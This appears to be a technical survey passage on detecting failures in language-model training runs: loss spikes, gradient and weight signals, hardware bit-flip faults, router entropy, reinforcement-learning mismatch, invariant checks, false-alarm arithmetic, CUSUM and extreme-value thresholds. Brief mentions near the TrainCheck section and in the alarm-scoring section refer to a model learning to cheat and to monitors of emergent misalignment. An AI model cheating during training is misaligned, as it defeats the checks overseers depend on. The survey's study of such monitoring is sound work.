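1. A monitor can recognize a brief spike from the run's own recent values, without any other run.
2. Comparing runs of different size usually involves smoothing or thinning their logs.
3. Smoothing and thinning discard information that nobody can recover from the result.
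4. Looking for spikes leaves the log unchanged, so the comparison can still follow.

A monitor should search each raw log for spikes and save them in a separate event list before normalizing and comparing the curves, because normalizing first can remove the spikes.

The third premise does not apply to every part of the comparison. Dividing a log by a constant is harmless because it shrinks the spike and the noise equally, which leaves the robust z-score unchanged. Converting steps to fractions is also harmless if every row is kept. The order of operations does matter for averaging, resampling, and subtracting a noisy reference. If the reference run has independent noise of the same size, subtracting it lowers the K2-Horizon spike's z-score from 15 to 10.6, as differencing does. A spike in the reference would also appear as a false dip in the monitored run.

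Finding the spikes first makes the comparison more accurate. The largest spike on the 375B model's accepted trajectory in phase 1 was roughly 11.4 nats high. If it reached that height for only one step, a 100-step average would turn it into a rise of 0.11 lasting 100 steps, or about 13% of a loss of 0.89. An analyst could mistake this for a moderate but much longer problem. With an event list, the analyst can leave the spike out of the average and mark the gap.

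The list also explains why a curve failed to collapse onto the others. Bergsma and colleagues varied Adam's averaging settings and found that some runs had early loss spikes and did not recover promptly. The normalized curves for those runs stayed above the others. Someone looking only at the smoothed curves might think the settings had caused a gradual difference, when it had begun with a spike.

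The Celerity fault, which began at a restart, is another reason to include restarts and configuration changes in the list. These four entries come from phase 1 of the 375B run, as *K2-Horizon* describes it:

| Event | Step | Tokens seen | Fraction of phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss begins to climb from 0.9 to 5.4 (erased branch) | 84,114 | 2.82 trillion | 40.1% |
| Training resumes from an earlier step | 82,001 | 2.75 trillion | 39.0% |
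| Loss jumps from 0.9 to about 18 (erased branch) | About 199,555 | 6.70 trillion | 95.0% |
| Training resumes from the latest checkpoint | 199,500 | 6.69 trillion | 95.0% |

Each entry has all three positions, so an analyst can place it on any chart without stretching or averaging it. A full list would also give each event's duration, peak z-score and batch number.

### Events that only a comparison can reveal

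The first premise has exceptions because some events, such as the slow separation in the Celerity run, are abnormal only relative to other runs. Searching one log will not find them. The normalized comparison is meant to catch these events, and finding spikes first does not interfere with it.

A brief event can be abnormal only in comparison with other runs. A small dip might be normal if every run dips at the same duplicated text, but suspicious if only one run dips there or only one doesn't. Event lists can show these differences, which smoothed curves would hide. The comparison is most informative when the runs trained on the same batches, as the 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models did.

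Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, show why shared batches help. They trained the same language model twice on the same sequence of batches, with different random starting weights. The ordinary fluctuations in training loss coincided because they came from the text, but the spikes could occur at different steps.

Subtracting one such run from the other therefore cancels some of the ordinary noise. If both runs fluctuate by σ and their fluctuations have a correlation of ρ, the difference fluctuates by

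σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With σ = 0.012 and ρ = 0.95, the noise in the difference is 0.0038. A one-step rise of 0.03 in one run would be 2.5 times the noise in that run's log but 7.9 times the noise in the difference. If ρ is below 0.5, subtraction makes the noise worse. The benefit may be modest in practice, since the runs that Liu and colleagues started from different weights differed by 0.011 on average even with the same data order. The subtraction must use the raw logs, matched by batch number, before any smoothing.

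If two runs spike on the same batch, the text or some shared software is a likely cause. The two lists will also overlap by chance, so an analyst should estimate how often. The 7B model had 403 spike episodes on its accepted trajectory and the 32B model had 100. If the episodes were independent and evenly spread over 1.1 million steps, the expected number of 32B episodes starting within ten steps of a 7B episode would be

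100 × 403 × 21 / 1,100,000 ≈ 0.8.

Ten such matches would be strong evidence of a common cause, but two would not, especially because spikes tend to cluster in certain parts of a run, which produces more chance matches. Other researchers can count the matches from the published logs.

A loss spike in only one run does not rule out the data as a cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that repeated phrases found in batches with loss spikes could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, and could stop causing it after reshuffling. The same phrases also appeared in batches without spikes. Removing such text reduced the frequency of spikes on average, so the text did contribute, but its effect depended on the model's state.

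An analyst can also use the event list from one run to search another for weaker anomalies. Suppose one model has 100 clear spikes and the analyst wants to know whether a second model reacted to the same batches. If the noise were normally distributed, searching all 1.1 million steps of the second log for values three standard deviations above the baseline would produce about 1,500 false matches. Checking only the 100 batches from the first list would produce about 0.14 false matches on average. The analyst can therefore detect reactions too small to count as spikes in the second log, provided they kept the raw loss for those steps.

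## Whether gradients and internal signals warn before the loss does

A fault can disturb the gradients or weights before it raises the loss, because the damage affects the loss only when the changed model processes later batches. Monitoring gradients and weights might therefore give an earlier warning. The gradient norm is the obvious candidate because most runs already log it.

### The gradient norm before a spike

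*K2-Horizon* tests whether the gradient norm predicts spikes that arose naturally in the 375B run. The K2 Team modeled the probability that a spike begins at a given step, using the norm over the preceding steps and allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable relation to spikes.

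Even within ten steps of a spike's onset, a high norm is weak evidence that one is coming. Phase 1 had 83 spike episodes in 210,000 accepted steps, or about one per 2,500 steps. If the norm is two standard deviations above normal, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9² = 3.6, to about one in 700. An engineer who paused training each time would nearly always find no spike. The K2 Team also does not count the rise as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike when it occurs so close to the onset.

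Logging the norm after clipping would remove most of this information, since every norm above the limit of 1 would appear as 1. The most extreme gradients can even appear as 0, because clipping multiplies a large gradient by limit/norm, which is zero when the norm is infinite. Altenbernd and Wiesner saw this happen when they injected hardware faults. The norm can overflow to infinity even if every entry is finite. In 32-bit arithmetic, squaring an entry of 10²⁰ gives 10⁴⁰, which exceeds the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. When the clipped gradient is zero, the optimizer continues on momentum, its running average of past gradients.

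### Hardware faults and the size of an update

Altenbernd and Wiesner trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They used bfloat16, a number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the evaluation loss. Flipping the exponent's fifth-lowest bit, for example, multiplies or divides a number by 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

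Different metrics reacted to faults in different places. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, never caused such a jump in the gradient norm, but when they occurred in the calculation of attention scores, the largest score rose to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. A monitor that tracks only the gradient norm would miss these faults.

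The optimizer determines how much a bad gradient changes the model, so the researchers also tracked the size of the updates. For each group of parameters, they computed the root mean square of Adam's update, and they called the largest result R. When a fault corrupted a few consecutive steps, R jumped immediately and the loss climbed over the steps that followed. Their detector flags a step if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG).

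Here ΔR is the absolute change in R since the previous step, μ is the average ΔR during warmup, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping. With α = 0.05, the limit is 20μ if the norm rises by 1, and 2μ if it rises by 100. The detector always flags an infinite or undefined norm, but otherwise it cannot fire unless the norm rises. Using clipped norms would badly weaken the detector, since ΔG could never exceed 1.

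After an alarm, the program recomputes the step from the same weights and batch. A healthy step should give the same ΔR, while a corrupted one most likely will not. The program then replaces the bad update with the recomputed one, so recovery takes one extra step instead of a return to a checkpoint. The researchers tested this over 10,000 steps, injecting a fault about every 100 steps, with each fault lasting one to five steps.

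| Evaluation loss | 60M (12 runs) | 350M (6 runs) | 1.3B (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults with detection and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

The detector raised no false alarms in the healthy runs and slowed training by about 1%. But the test was easier than real monitoring. All the faults were artificial and far more frequent than the disruptions Google reported for its Gemini models, which came every one to two weeks. The researchers also targeted the two most sensitive calculations and switched off the faults during recomputation, whereas a failing chip might repeat its error.

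Recomputation could still help sort natural spikes by cause. One *K2-Horizon* spike recurred at nearly the same step in five of the six replays that reached it, so a random hardware error is an unlikely explanation.

### Small errors that accumulate in the weights

An error too small to notice in any one step can still leave a pattern in the weights if it always pushes them the same way. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in models that use FlashAttention. This fast implementation of attention never stores the full table of attention scores, so engineers cannot log the largest score without changing the code or recomputing the scores. In low precision, its backward pass can also produce rounding errors that favor one direction.

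Suppose each of n contributions to the weights contains the same small error M plus random noise. Their sum is

nM + noise of order √n.

If M is a hundredth of the noise in one contribution, then, in units of that noise, the accumulated error after 100 contributions is 1 and the accumulated noise is 10. After 10,000 contributions, both are 100. After a million, the error is 10,000 and the noise is 1,000.

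To find the accumulated error, the researchers subtract the weights of 500 steps ago from the current weights. This removes the starting values and the older training, which would otherwise hide a recent change. They then compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the difference, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. An error that always pushes the same way makes a few singular values dominate. One summary is the stable rank,

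(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest. Singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 4, while 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.3.

The test model had 8 billion parameters and used about 1 billion for each token. The researchers injected a lasting fault by deleting fraction bits from two quantities in the backward pass of attention, leaving each with two, one or no fraction bits. With none left, 1.75 becomes 1 and 3.9 becomes 2. The deletion always moves a number toward zero, so the errors do not cancel as ordinary rounding errors tend to.

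In the run with no fraction bits, the stable rank of the 500-step update was 51% of its value in a healthy run by step 15,000. The stable rank of the weights was still 96% of its healthy value, and the size of the update was 104%. The loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a standard test was still improving. The loss began rising about 4,000 steps later, near step 19,000.

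For milder faults, it helped to combine the query and key weights, W_q and W_k. Attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product, which changes by approximately

ΔW_q W_kᵀ + W_q ΔW_kᵀ.

With one fraction bit left, a related measure of how evenly the singular values are spread was 16.6% below normal at step 35,000 for the separate updates and 25.8% below for the product. The loss turned upward at about step 36,000. With two bits left, the measure was 3.5% below normal for the separate updates and 9.9% below for the product.

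The 500-step window helps because the fault persists. An error in a single step would add its effect only once, while the noise from 500 independent updates would be about 22 times the noise from one. As in smoothing, the best window is as long as the event. The result does not contradict the K2 Team's finding about the gradient norm, since a slow fault in the weights leaves more time for a warning than a sudden spike does. Deeper rollbacks sometimes prevented natural spikes, so some of those spikes may also have slow causes. This would be hard to test on the 375B run because most of the checkpoints that the K2 Team kept are too far apart for a 500-step window.

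Huang and colleagues tested their attention monitor only on injected faults. The monitor also requires a healthy run for comparison, because normal updates can be concentrated in a few directions too. A developer training a very large model for the first time would not have a healthy run at that size.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, studied a FlashAttention failure that occurs without any injected error. Users had reported that a small GPT-2 model could fail when trained with FlashAttention in low precision, and the researchers reproduced the problem. They measured how closely each input h to a layer lines up with u, the direction to which the layer's weight matrix responds most strongly:

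alignment = h·u / (‖h‖‖u‖).

In a healthy layer, the alignment is positive for some inputs and negative for others, with an average near zero. If the alignment has the same sign for nearly all inputs, the layer has largely stopped distinguishing between them. An approximate analysis of a simple network suggests that training then keeps increasing the matrix's largest singular value, which enlarges the activations and gradients.

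In the failing run, the average alignment had fallen below −0.2 by step 6,671. The largest singular value of the weights began to look abnormal around step 8,000, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. A similar measure of gradient size fell from 0.08 to 0.01 while the problem developed, so an alarm for large gradients would not have helped. In a second model, the researchers caused a failure by raising the learning rate fivefold. Its average alignment reached about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647.

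These lead times are long, and one comes from a naturally occurring fault. But the researchers chose which layer to examine after seeing where the weights had become abnormal. A live monitor would have to watch many layers, each of which could raise a false alarm. Each failure also had only one stable run for comparison, which is too few to estimate how often healthy layers lose their balance. The sign of u is also arbitrary, so an average of −0.2 can become +0.2 without any change in the model. An alarm should therefore use the absolute value.

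### How a router chooses its experts

Huang and colleagues ran their tests on a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router scores every expert and converts the scores into probabilities, and the researchers track the entropy of these probabilities for each token. With 128 experts, the entropy is at most ln 128 ≈ 4.85, and it approaches zero as the router puts nearly all the probability on one expert.

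Counting how many tokens each expert receives can miss this collapse. If the router sends each token to one expert with near certainty but divides the tokens equally among all 128, the workload is balanced even though the routing entropy of every token is near zero.

Some developers instead monitor how similar the experts' weight vectors in the router are, but this can be misleading. Suppose two experts have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Adding 5 to every entry gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), with a similarity of 0.98. For any given token, both scores change by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Two released models also differ in average similarity, which is about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet both have about 94% of the maximum entropy.

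Huang and colleagues tested the router monitor by varying the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of a penalty that encourages balanced workloads. Without the penalty, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further. With the penalty, several runs recovered, but the entropy stayed low at the highest learning rate. The settings were deliberately unstable, with learning rates up to a thousand times the lowest tested, and the researchers do not report how much earlier the entropy changed than the loss. A fixed alarm threshold would also be risky, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model, has only about half of the maximum entropy.

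Reading the router's entropy together with the singular-value measure for the attention query-key product can show which part of a model is failing. At step 15,000 of the run with the most severe attention fault, the attention measure was about 13% below normal, while the router's entropy was within 0.6% of normal. Changing the balancing penalty instead moved the router's entropy much more than the attention measure.

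### Mismatch in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers another internal signal. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Both use the same parameters, but differences in rounding and implementation lead them to slightly different probabilities for the same token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, compute a ratio for each token,

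ρ = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program,

and define the mismatch at a step as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens. Ratios of 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99, for example, give a mismatch of 0.016.

The mismatch can grow without any deliberate interference. In one ordinary setup, it rose from 0.014 to 0.027 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained on math problems. In a 7-billion-parameter model without experts, it barely changed over the same number of steps. Growth was faster when the algorithm more often ignored tokens whose probabilities had changed too much since the responses were generated. (This is also called clipping, but it is separate from clipping the gradient norm.)

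To study the cause, Dong and colleagues multiplied the training weight of unlikely tokens by 1.2, 2 or 3. Even a factor of 1.2 made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Random weights that averaged 1 had no such effect, so here too only the consistent bias accumulated.

Early in the runs with altered weights, the mismatch had clearly increased while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal, and later all three became abnormal. The direct evidence that the mismatch changes first comes from these runs, where the distortion was injected. An early warning would be particularly useful for this kind of failure, because going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse.

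Other developers recommend different signals. *What Broke & Why* calls entropy the most predictive metric and says most failed runs show warnings 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' result, since the mismatch could change before entropy does, and entropy before reward. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats a surge in average response length as a warning and adjusts the learning rate in response. Ranking these signals fairly would require measuring all of them on the same runs, including healthy ones.

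A signal averaged over tokens can also miss the start of a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens, or even one, often trigger the collapse of a whole response. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program but 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of other tokens differ by about 0.001. A gap of 0.44 on one token in a response of 8,000 raises the average difference by only 0.00006. The developers therefore count the responses in which at least one token's probability differs by more than 0.4. In their runs, this count, the entropy and the gradient norm tended to rise together, which gives no evidence that any of them rises first.

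### Checking rules instead of looking for unusual values

Some faults leave all the usual metrics looking normal. In *TTrace* (2025), the loss and gradient norm of a training program with a software bug stayed close to those of a correct program for many steps. Monitors can instead check training invariants, which are rules that correct training must obey.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Its developers split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of certain small layers. The software clipped the gradients for these small layers on only one GPU, so the copies' weights gradually diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for 10 days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced it in a small model, merging the copies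 after 2,000 training steps raised the test loss by 2.7%, and merging them after 4,000 raised it by 4.7%.

The relevant invariant is that all copies of a layer must stay identical. A program can test this at any step without a baseline or healthy run for comparison. Jiang and colleagues' system, TrainCheck, finds such invariants automatically. It records what working training programs do, proposes relations that hold in those records, and works out when each one applies. For example, the rule about identical copies must not apply to layers that developers split instead of copying. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) gives another invariant, that an optimizer step should change the parameters.

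The researchers reproduced 20 errors from real training projects, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs. These results are stronger evidence than a test with artificial bit flips because the bugs were real and had varied causes. But TrainCheck detects only violations of correct behavior, so it would miss a learning rate that is too high or a model that learns to cheat while the software works correctly. Monitors that check activations for signs of misconduct address the problem of cheating.

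Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, apply similar checks before a long run begins. One of them trains a shortened copy of the model for a single step and compares its gradient g with a gradient g_ref from a separate, more precise implementation:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of two noise levels, one from repeating the same run and one from using lower precision. If these are 0.5% and 1%, the limit is 4%. Comparing whole gradients catches errors that comparing only their norms would miss. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a norm of 5, but s is 28%.

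Wen and colleagues' full set of checks found 61 naturally occurring problems across three training frameworks and five models in September and October 2026, and 32 of them were silent. A check before training cannot catch a fault that begins later, but engineers could repeat it whenever the setup changes. A one-step comparison after the Celerity run's restart, for example, might have exposed the faulty kernel immediately if the reference used a different one.

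## How rare events limit any alarm

Monitoring the gradients, weights and activations of every layer creates more chances both to catch a fault and to raise a false alarm. When real anomalies are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### How to measure an alarm

The false-alarm rate is how often a monitor goes off during healthy training, measured per step or per run. Recall is the share of real anomalies the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the alarm.

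Suppose 10 of a run's 450,000 steps contain a real anomaly. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step catches nine of them and raises about 450 false alarms, so its precision is only 2%. If a share π of steps is anomalous, R is the recall and F the false-alarm rate per step, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Cutting F to one in a million would raise the precision to 95%.

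Accuracy, the share of steps a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure for rare events because a monitor that never went off would be 99.998% accurate in this example. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) advise against accuracy for this reason in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. They put anomalies at 0.01% to 1% of the data in most applications, and at most one in 100,000 data points in many security applications.

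A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this on simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of the noise at step 500. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at step 112.

Standard scoring can count a slightly early alarm as false. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor that warns when a model's rate of misaligned behavior reaches 6%. If the rate is still below 6% at the checkpoint where the alarm occurs, the alarm counts as false, even if the rate reaches 6% soon afterward. Lead time avoids this problem by measuring how many steps before the 6% crossing the alarm occurs. In the 24 runs where lead time could be measured, the alarm came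 early in 4, on time in 16 and late in 4.

### The arithmetic of a long run

If noise is normal and independent, a step has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a robust z-score above 5. Over 450,000 steps, that gives 0.13 false alarms on average, or a 12% chance of at least one. A monitor that tracks 1,000 channels, such as the gradient norms of 1,000 parts of the model, would raise about 130 false alarms. Even if it caught all 10 real anomalies, only 7% of its alarms would be real.

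With normal noise, raising the threshold slightly, from 5 to 6.2, is enough to bring the total for all 1,000 channels back to about 0.13. The increase needed depends on how quickly large values become rare. Student's t distribution looks like the normal distribution near its center but has heavier tails, especially with fewer degrees of freedom. The table compares the three kinds of noise using the same robust z-score.

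| Noise | False alarms above z = 5, one channel | The same on 1,000 channels | Threshold for 0.13 false alarms on one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 130 | 5 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 670 | 670,000 | 30 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2,400 | 2.4 million | 138 |

The one-step K2-Horizon spike had a z-score of 15. Gaussian noise would essentially never produce a value that large, but Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom would produce about 100 of them in 450,000 steps.

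The noise in a batch's mean loss is probably not that heavy-tailed. In the first phase of the 375B run, normal noise would have produced about 0.06 spike episodes, and noise with five degrees of freedom would have produced about 310, half of them with a z below 5.9. *K2-Horizon* counts only 83 accepted episodes, but they were much taller, with a median peak z of about 17. This suggests something other than ordinary fluctuation caused most of them.

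Heavy tails are more of a problem for individual token losses and gradients. Chen and colleagues chose a robust z-score for token losses because they found that these losses were heavy-tailed. For gradients, researchers estimate a tail index a, where the chance of a value above x shrinks roughly as x⁻ᵃ. The variance is infinite when a is below 2. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports gradient noise consistent with an index of about 1.5. At that index, doubling the alarm threshold cuts false alarms by a factor of only 2.8.

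The index also varies within a model. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds indices near 2 for the attention matrices of a 287-million-parameter language model, but only 1.18 to 1.27 for one group of feed-forward matrices. The same threshold could therefore give very different false-alarm rates on different channels. These estimates describe gradient noise, so engineers still need to measure the tail of each statistic they log.

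Gradient noise also grows in proportion to the gradient, according to *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026). If the noise doubles after an engineer sets the threshold, a limit of 5 standard deviations becomes a limit of 2.5. If the noise is normally distributed, healthy steps would then cross the limit about once in 160 steps. Basing the threshold on a recent estimate of the noise, or using a logarithmic scale, reduces this problem.

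### When values are not independent

Correlation between neighboring steps clusters the steps above a threshold without changing their expected number. Ten such steps might form two episodes of five instead of ten separate episodes. More runs would then have no false alarms, while others would have several in a row.

Correlation between neighboring values increases false alarms more when a monitor averages steps. Suppose a monitor averages each block of 100 steps and sets its limit at five times the noise those averages would have if the values were independent. Over 450,000 steps, it would raise about 0.001 false alarms if the values were independent, but about eight if they were correlated as in the earlier smoothing example. Measuring the noise from 100-step averages in the log of a healthy run avoids this error.

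Channels can be correlated too. In *K2-V2*, spikes in the gradient norm and the loss followed a similar pattern over time, so two alarms at the same step are weaker evidence than two independent alarms would be. Both kinds of spike were more common early in training, so a false-alarm rate estimated from healthy late steps would be too low for early ones.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

A threshold on single values ignores everything that came before. It is the best way to catch a change at the very step it happens, as Xie and colleagues explain, but it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

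S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k).

At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. Compute z(t), the residual divided by the noise.
2. Subtract a small allowance k, usually half the shift one wants to detect.
3. Add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it is negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit h.

In healthy training, z averages zero, so the allowance k keeps pulling the sum back down. The sum climbs if the average of z rises by more than k and stays there. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

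The Page–Hinkley test does not reset its sum. It computes M(t) = M(t − 1) + z(t) − k and raises an alarm when M has risen more than h above its lowest value so far. With the same inputs, this is the same test, as four steps with k = 0.5 show:

| Step | z | CUSUM sum S | Page–Hinkley sum M | Lowest M so far | M minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
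| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 1.5 |

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the two names to separate fields. Quality-control researchers cite a 1954 paper by Page, while researchers who study changing data streams use the name Page–Hinkley, after a 1971 paper by Hinkley. There is little about normal variation in the data-stream literature, but if the noise isn't divided out, the same limit h could be strict for one metric and loose for another.

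Xie and colleagues give CUSUM's average delay for a very low false-alarm rate α as approximately

delay ≈ |ln α| / D,

where D is the KL divergence between the values after and before the change. For normal noise and a shift of δ times the noise, D = δ²/2. Take the shift of 0.006, half the usual noise, and allow one false alarm per 4.5 million steps, or one in ten runs. Then |ln α| is 15.3, D is 0.125, and the delay is about 123 steps. A single-value threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 370,000 steps on average.

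CUSUM also catches a slow drift. With k = 0.25 and a limit of 30.6, which matches this false-alarm rate, a drift of 0.00001 per step would trigger an alarm after about 570 steps, when the loss is only half the usual noise above its baseline. But it would miss the one-step K2-Horizon spike, which adds 14.75 to the sum, less than half the limit. CUSUM therefore needs a separate spike threshold, as the EMA does.

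The baseline matters more for CUSUM than for a spike threshold, because CUSUM also accumulates small errors in the baseline. If the baseline is too low by 0.3 times the noise, the sum grows by 0.05 per step and causes a false alarm after about 600 steps. A running-median baseline can also hide a drift. With a 2,100-step window, a drift of 0.000001 per step would leave a residual of 0.001, which is below the allowance, so the sum would not build up.

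In the image-encoder study, Kakati used a version of Page–Hinkley that detects both rises and falls with one sum, subtracting the same allowance at every checkpoint. The sum therefore drifts downward even when nothing changes, and after 28 checkpoints the drift looks like a fall of 14. Kakati compensated by setting the limit from control runs of the same length.

The monitors that caught the most declines each caught 9 of 26, but their false-alarm rates differed widely, which recall alone would not show. One monitor, based on an estimate of the features' dimension, went off in six or seven of 13 healthy runs, while another, based on part of the training loss, went off in two.

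### Thresholds from extreme-value theory

If the shape of the noise is unknown, an engineer could set the threshold from healthy logs. A log of 50,000 steps is too short to show directly which value healthy training exceeds once in 4.5 million steps, but extreme-value theory can be used to estimate that value by extrapolating from the largest values in the log.

Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, explain the usual method. The analyst chooses a fairly high level u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which values exceed it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A negative ξ means that values have an upper limit, zero means an exponential tail, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail. If a share λ of values exceeds u and the target false-alarm rate is p, the threshold is

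u + (σ/ξ) × [(λ/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(λ/p) when ξ is zero.

Suppose 2% of healthy z-scores exceed 2.05, σ is 0.4, and the estimated ξ is zero. For one false alarm per 4.5 million steps, λ/p is 90,000 and the threshold is 6.6. The standard error of ξ is roughly 1/√n for n exceedances. The next table shows how far the threshold moves if ξ is off by one standard error and σ stays the same.

| Values above u | ξ one standard error lower | ξ = 0 | ξ one standard error higher |
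|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 17 |

With only 30 exceedances, the alarm threshold could be 4, which normal noise would cross about 14 times per run, or 17, which would miss the K2-Horizon spike. Lowering u provides more values, but they may be too ordinary to show the shape of the tail. As analysts raised u for 154 flood measurements from the River Nidd in England, the estimated ξ fell from about 0.5, which implies a very heavy tail, to about −0.5, which implies a firm upper limit.

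Murphy and colleagues choose u automatically by resampling the data and checking how well the fitted distribution matches each sample. They also include the uncertainty in u, because treating it as known makes the final margin of error too small. Their method assumes independent values from an unchanging distribution, so an analyst should remove the trend from a training log and count each episode once, by its peak. DSPOT, a method for live data described in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021), removes slow changes by subtracting a moving average of normal values.

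Tests of such thresholds usually involve much higher false-alarm rates. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 exceedances and aims for a rate of 1%, which would give 4,500 false alarms in 450,000 steps. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tests rates of 1% and 0.1% but not extrapolation to rates too low to observe in the data. Conformal thresholds work without a formula for the tail but need many more healthy examples.

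Past anomalies further complicate the fit. If a healthy-looking log contains one spike with a z of 950, the analyst must decide whether to treat it as noise. Including it makes the tail look very heavy and raises the threshold, but excluding it assumes it was an anomaly, which may be what the analyst needed the threshold to determine.

A small number of past anomalies also leaves a monitor's recall uncertain. If a monitor caught four of the five known cases, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 28% to 99%. Similarly, a monitor with no false alarms in three healthy runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63% per run. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tests alarms on three random seeds and concludes only that alarms came within 60 steps of a fault and that false alarms took at least 140 steps to appear. These results do not establish a false-alarm rate of zero.

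### A test on 300 real runs

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest direct test of failure alarms on language-model logs. They selected 100 failed public runs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures were surges in KL divergence, collapses in reward, jumps in loss without recovery, and infinite or undefined values.

Each monitor examined a run at up to four checkpoints between 10% and 90% of its planned length. It could use everything logged up to that point and raise one alarm per run. The researchers set each monitor's threshold using runs from other sources, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. Stopping a run after an alarm would save computation if the run was failing, but would cut it short if it was healthy.

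| Monitor | Failures caught | Average budget saved per failed run | Average budget lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 7% | 15% |
| Boosted decision trees | 41% | 20% | 17% |

The best monitor, a set of decision trees applied to statistics of the curves, had a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 51%. If all runs had the same budget, stopping a run whenever the monitor raised an alarm would save the equivalent of 20 full runs among the 100 failures and lose the equivalent of 34 among the 200 healthy runs. Saving a checkpoint for later inspection would avoid most of that loss.

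The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many runs fail. The trees caught 41 failures and raised about 41 false alarms, so half of their alarms were correct. But the researchers had arranged for one third of the runs to be failures. If only 2% of runs failed, the same monitor would catch about 8 of the 20 failures in 1,000 runs and raise about 200 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

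Warnings also became less reliable the earlier they came before a failure. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time when the data ended 2% of the budget before the failure, and 67% of the time when the data ended 10% before, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's most useful evidence came from the latest part of the log. Given only the first 10% of the run, it did little better than chance.

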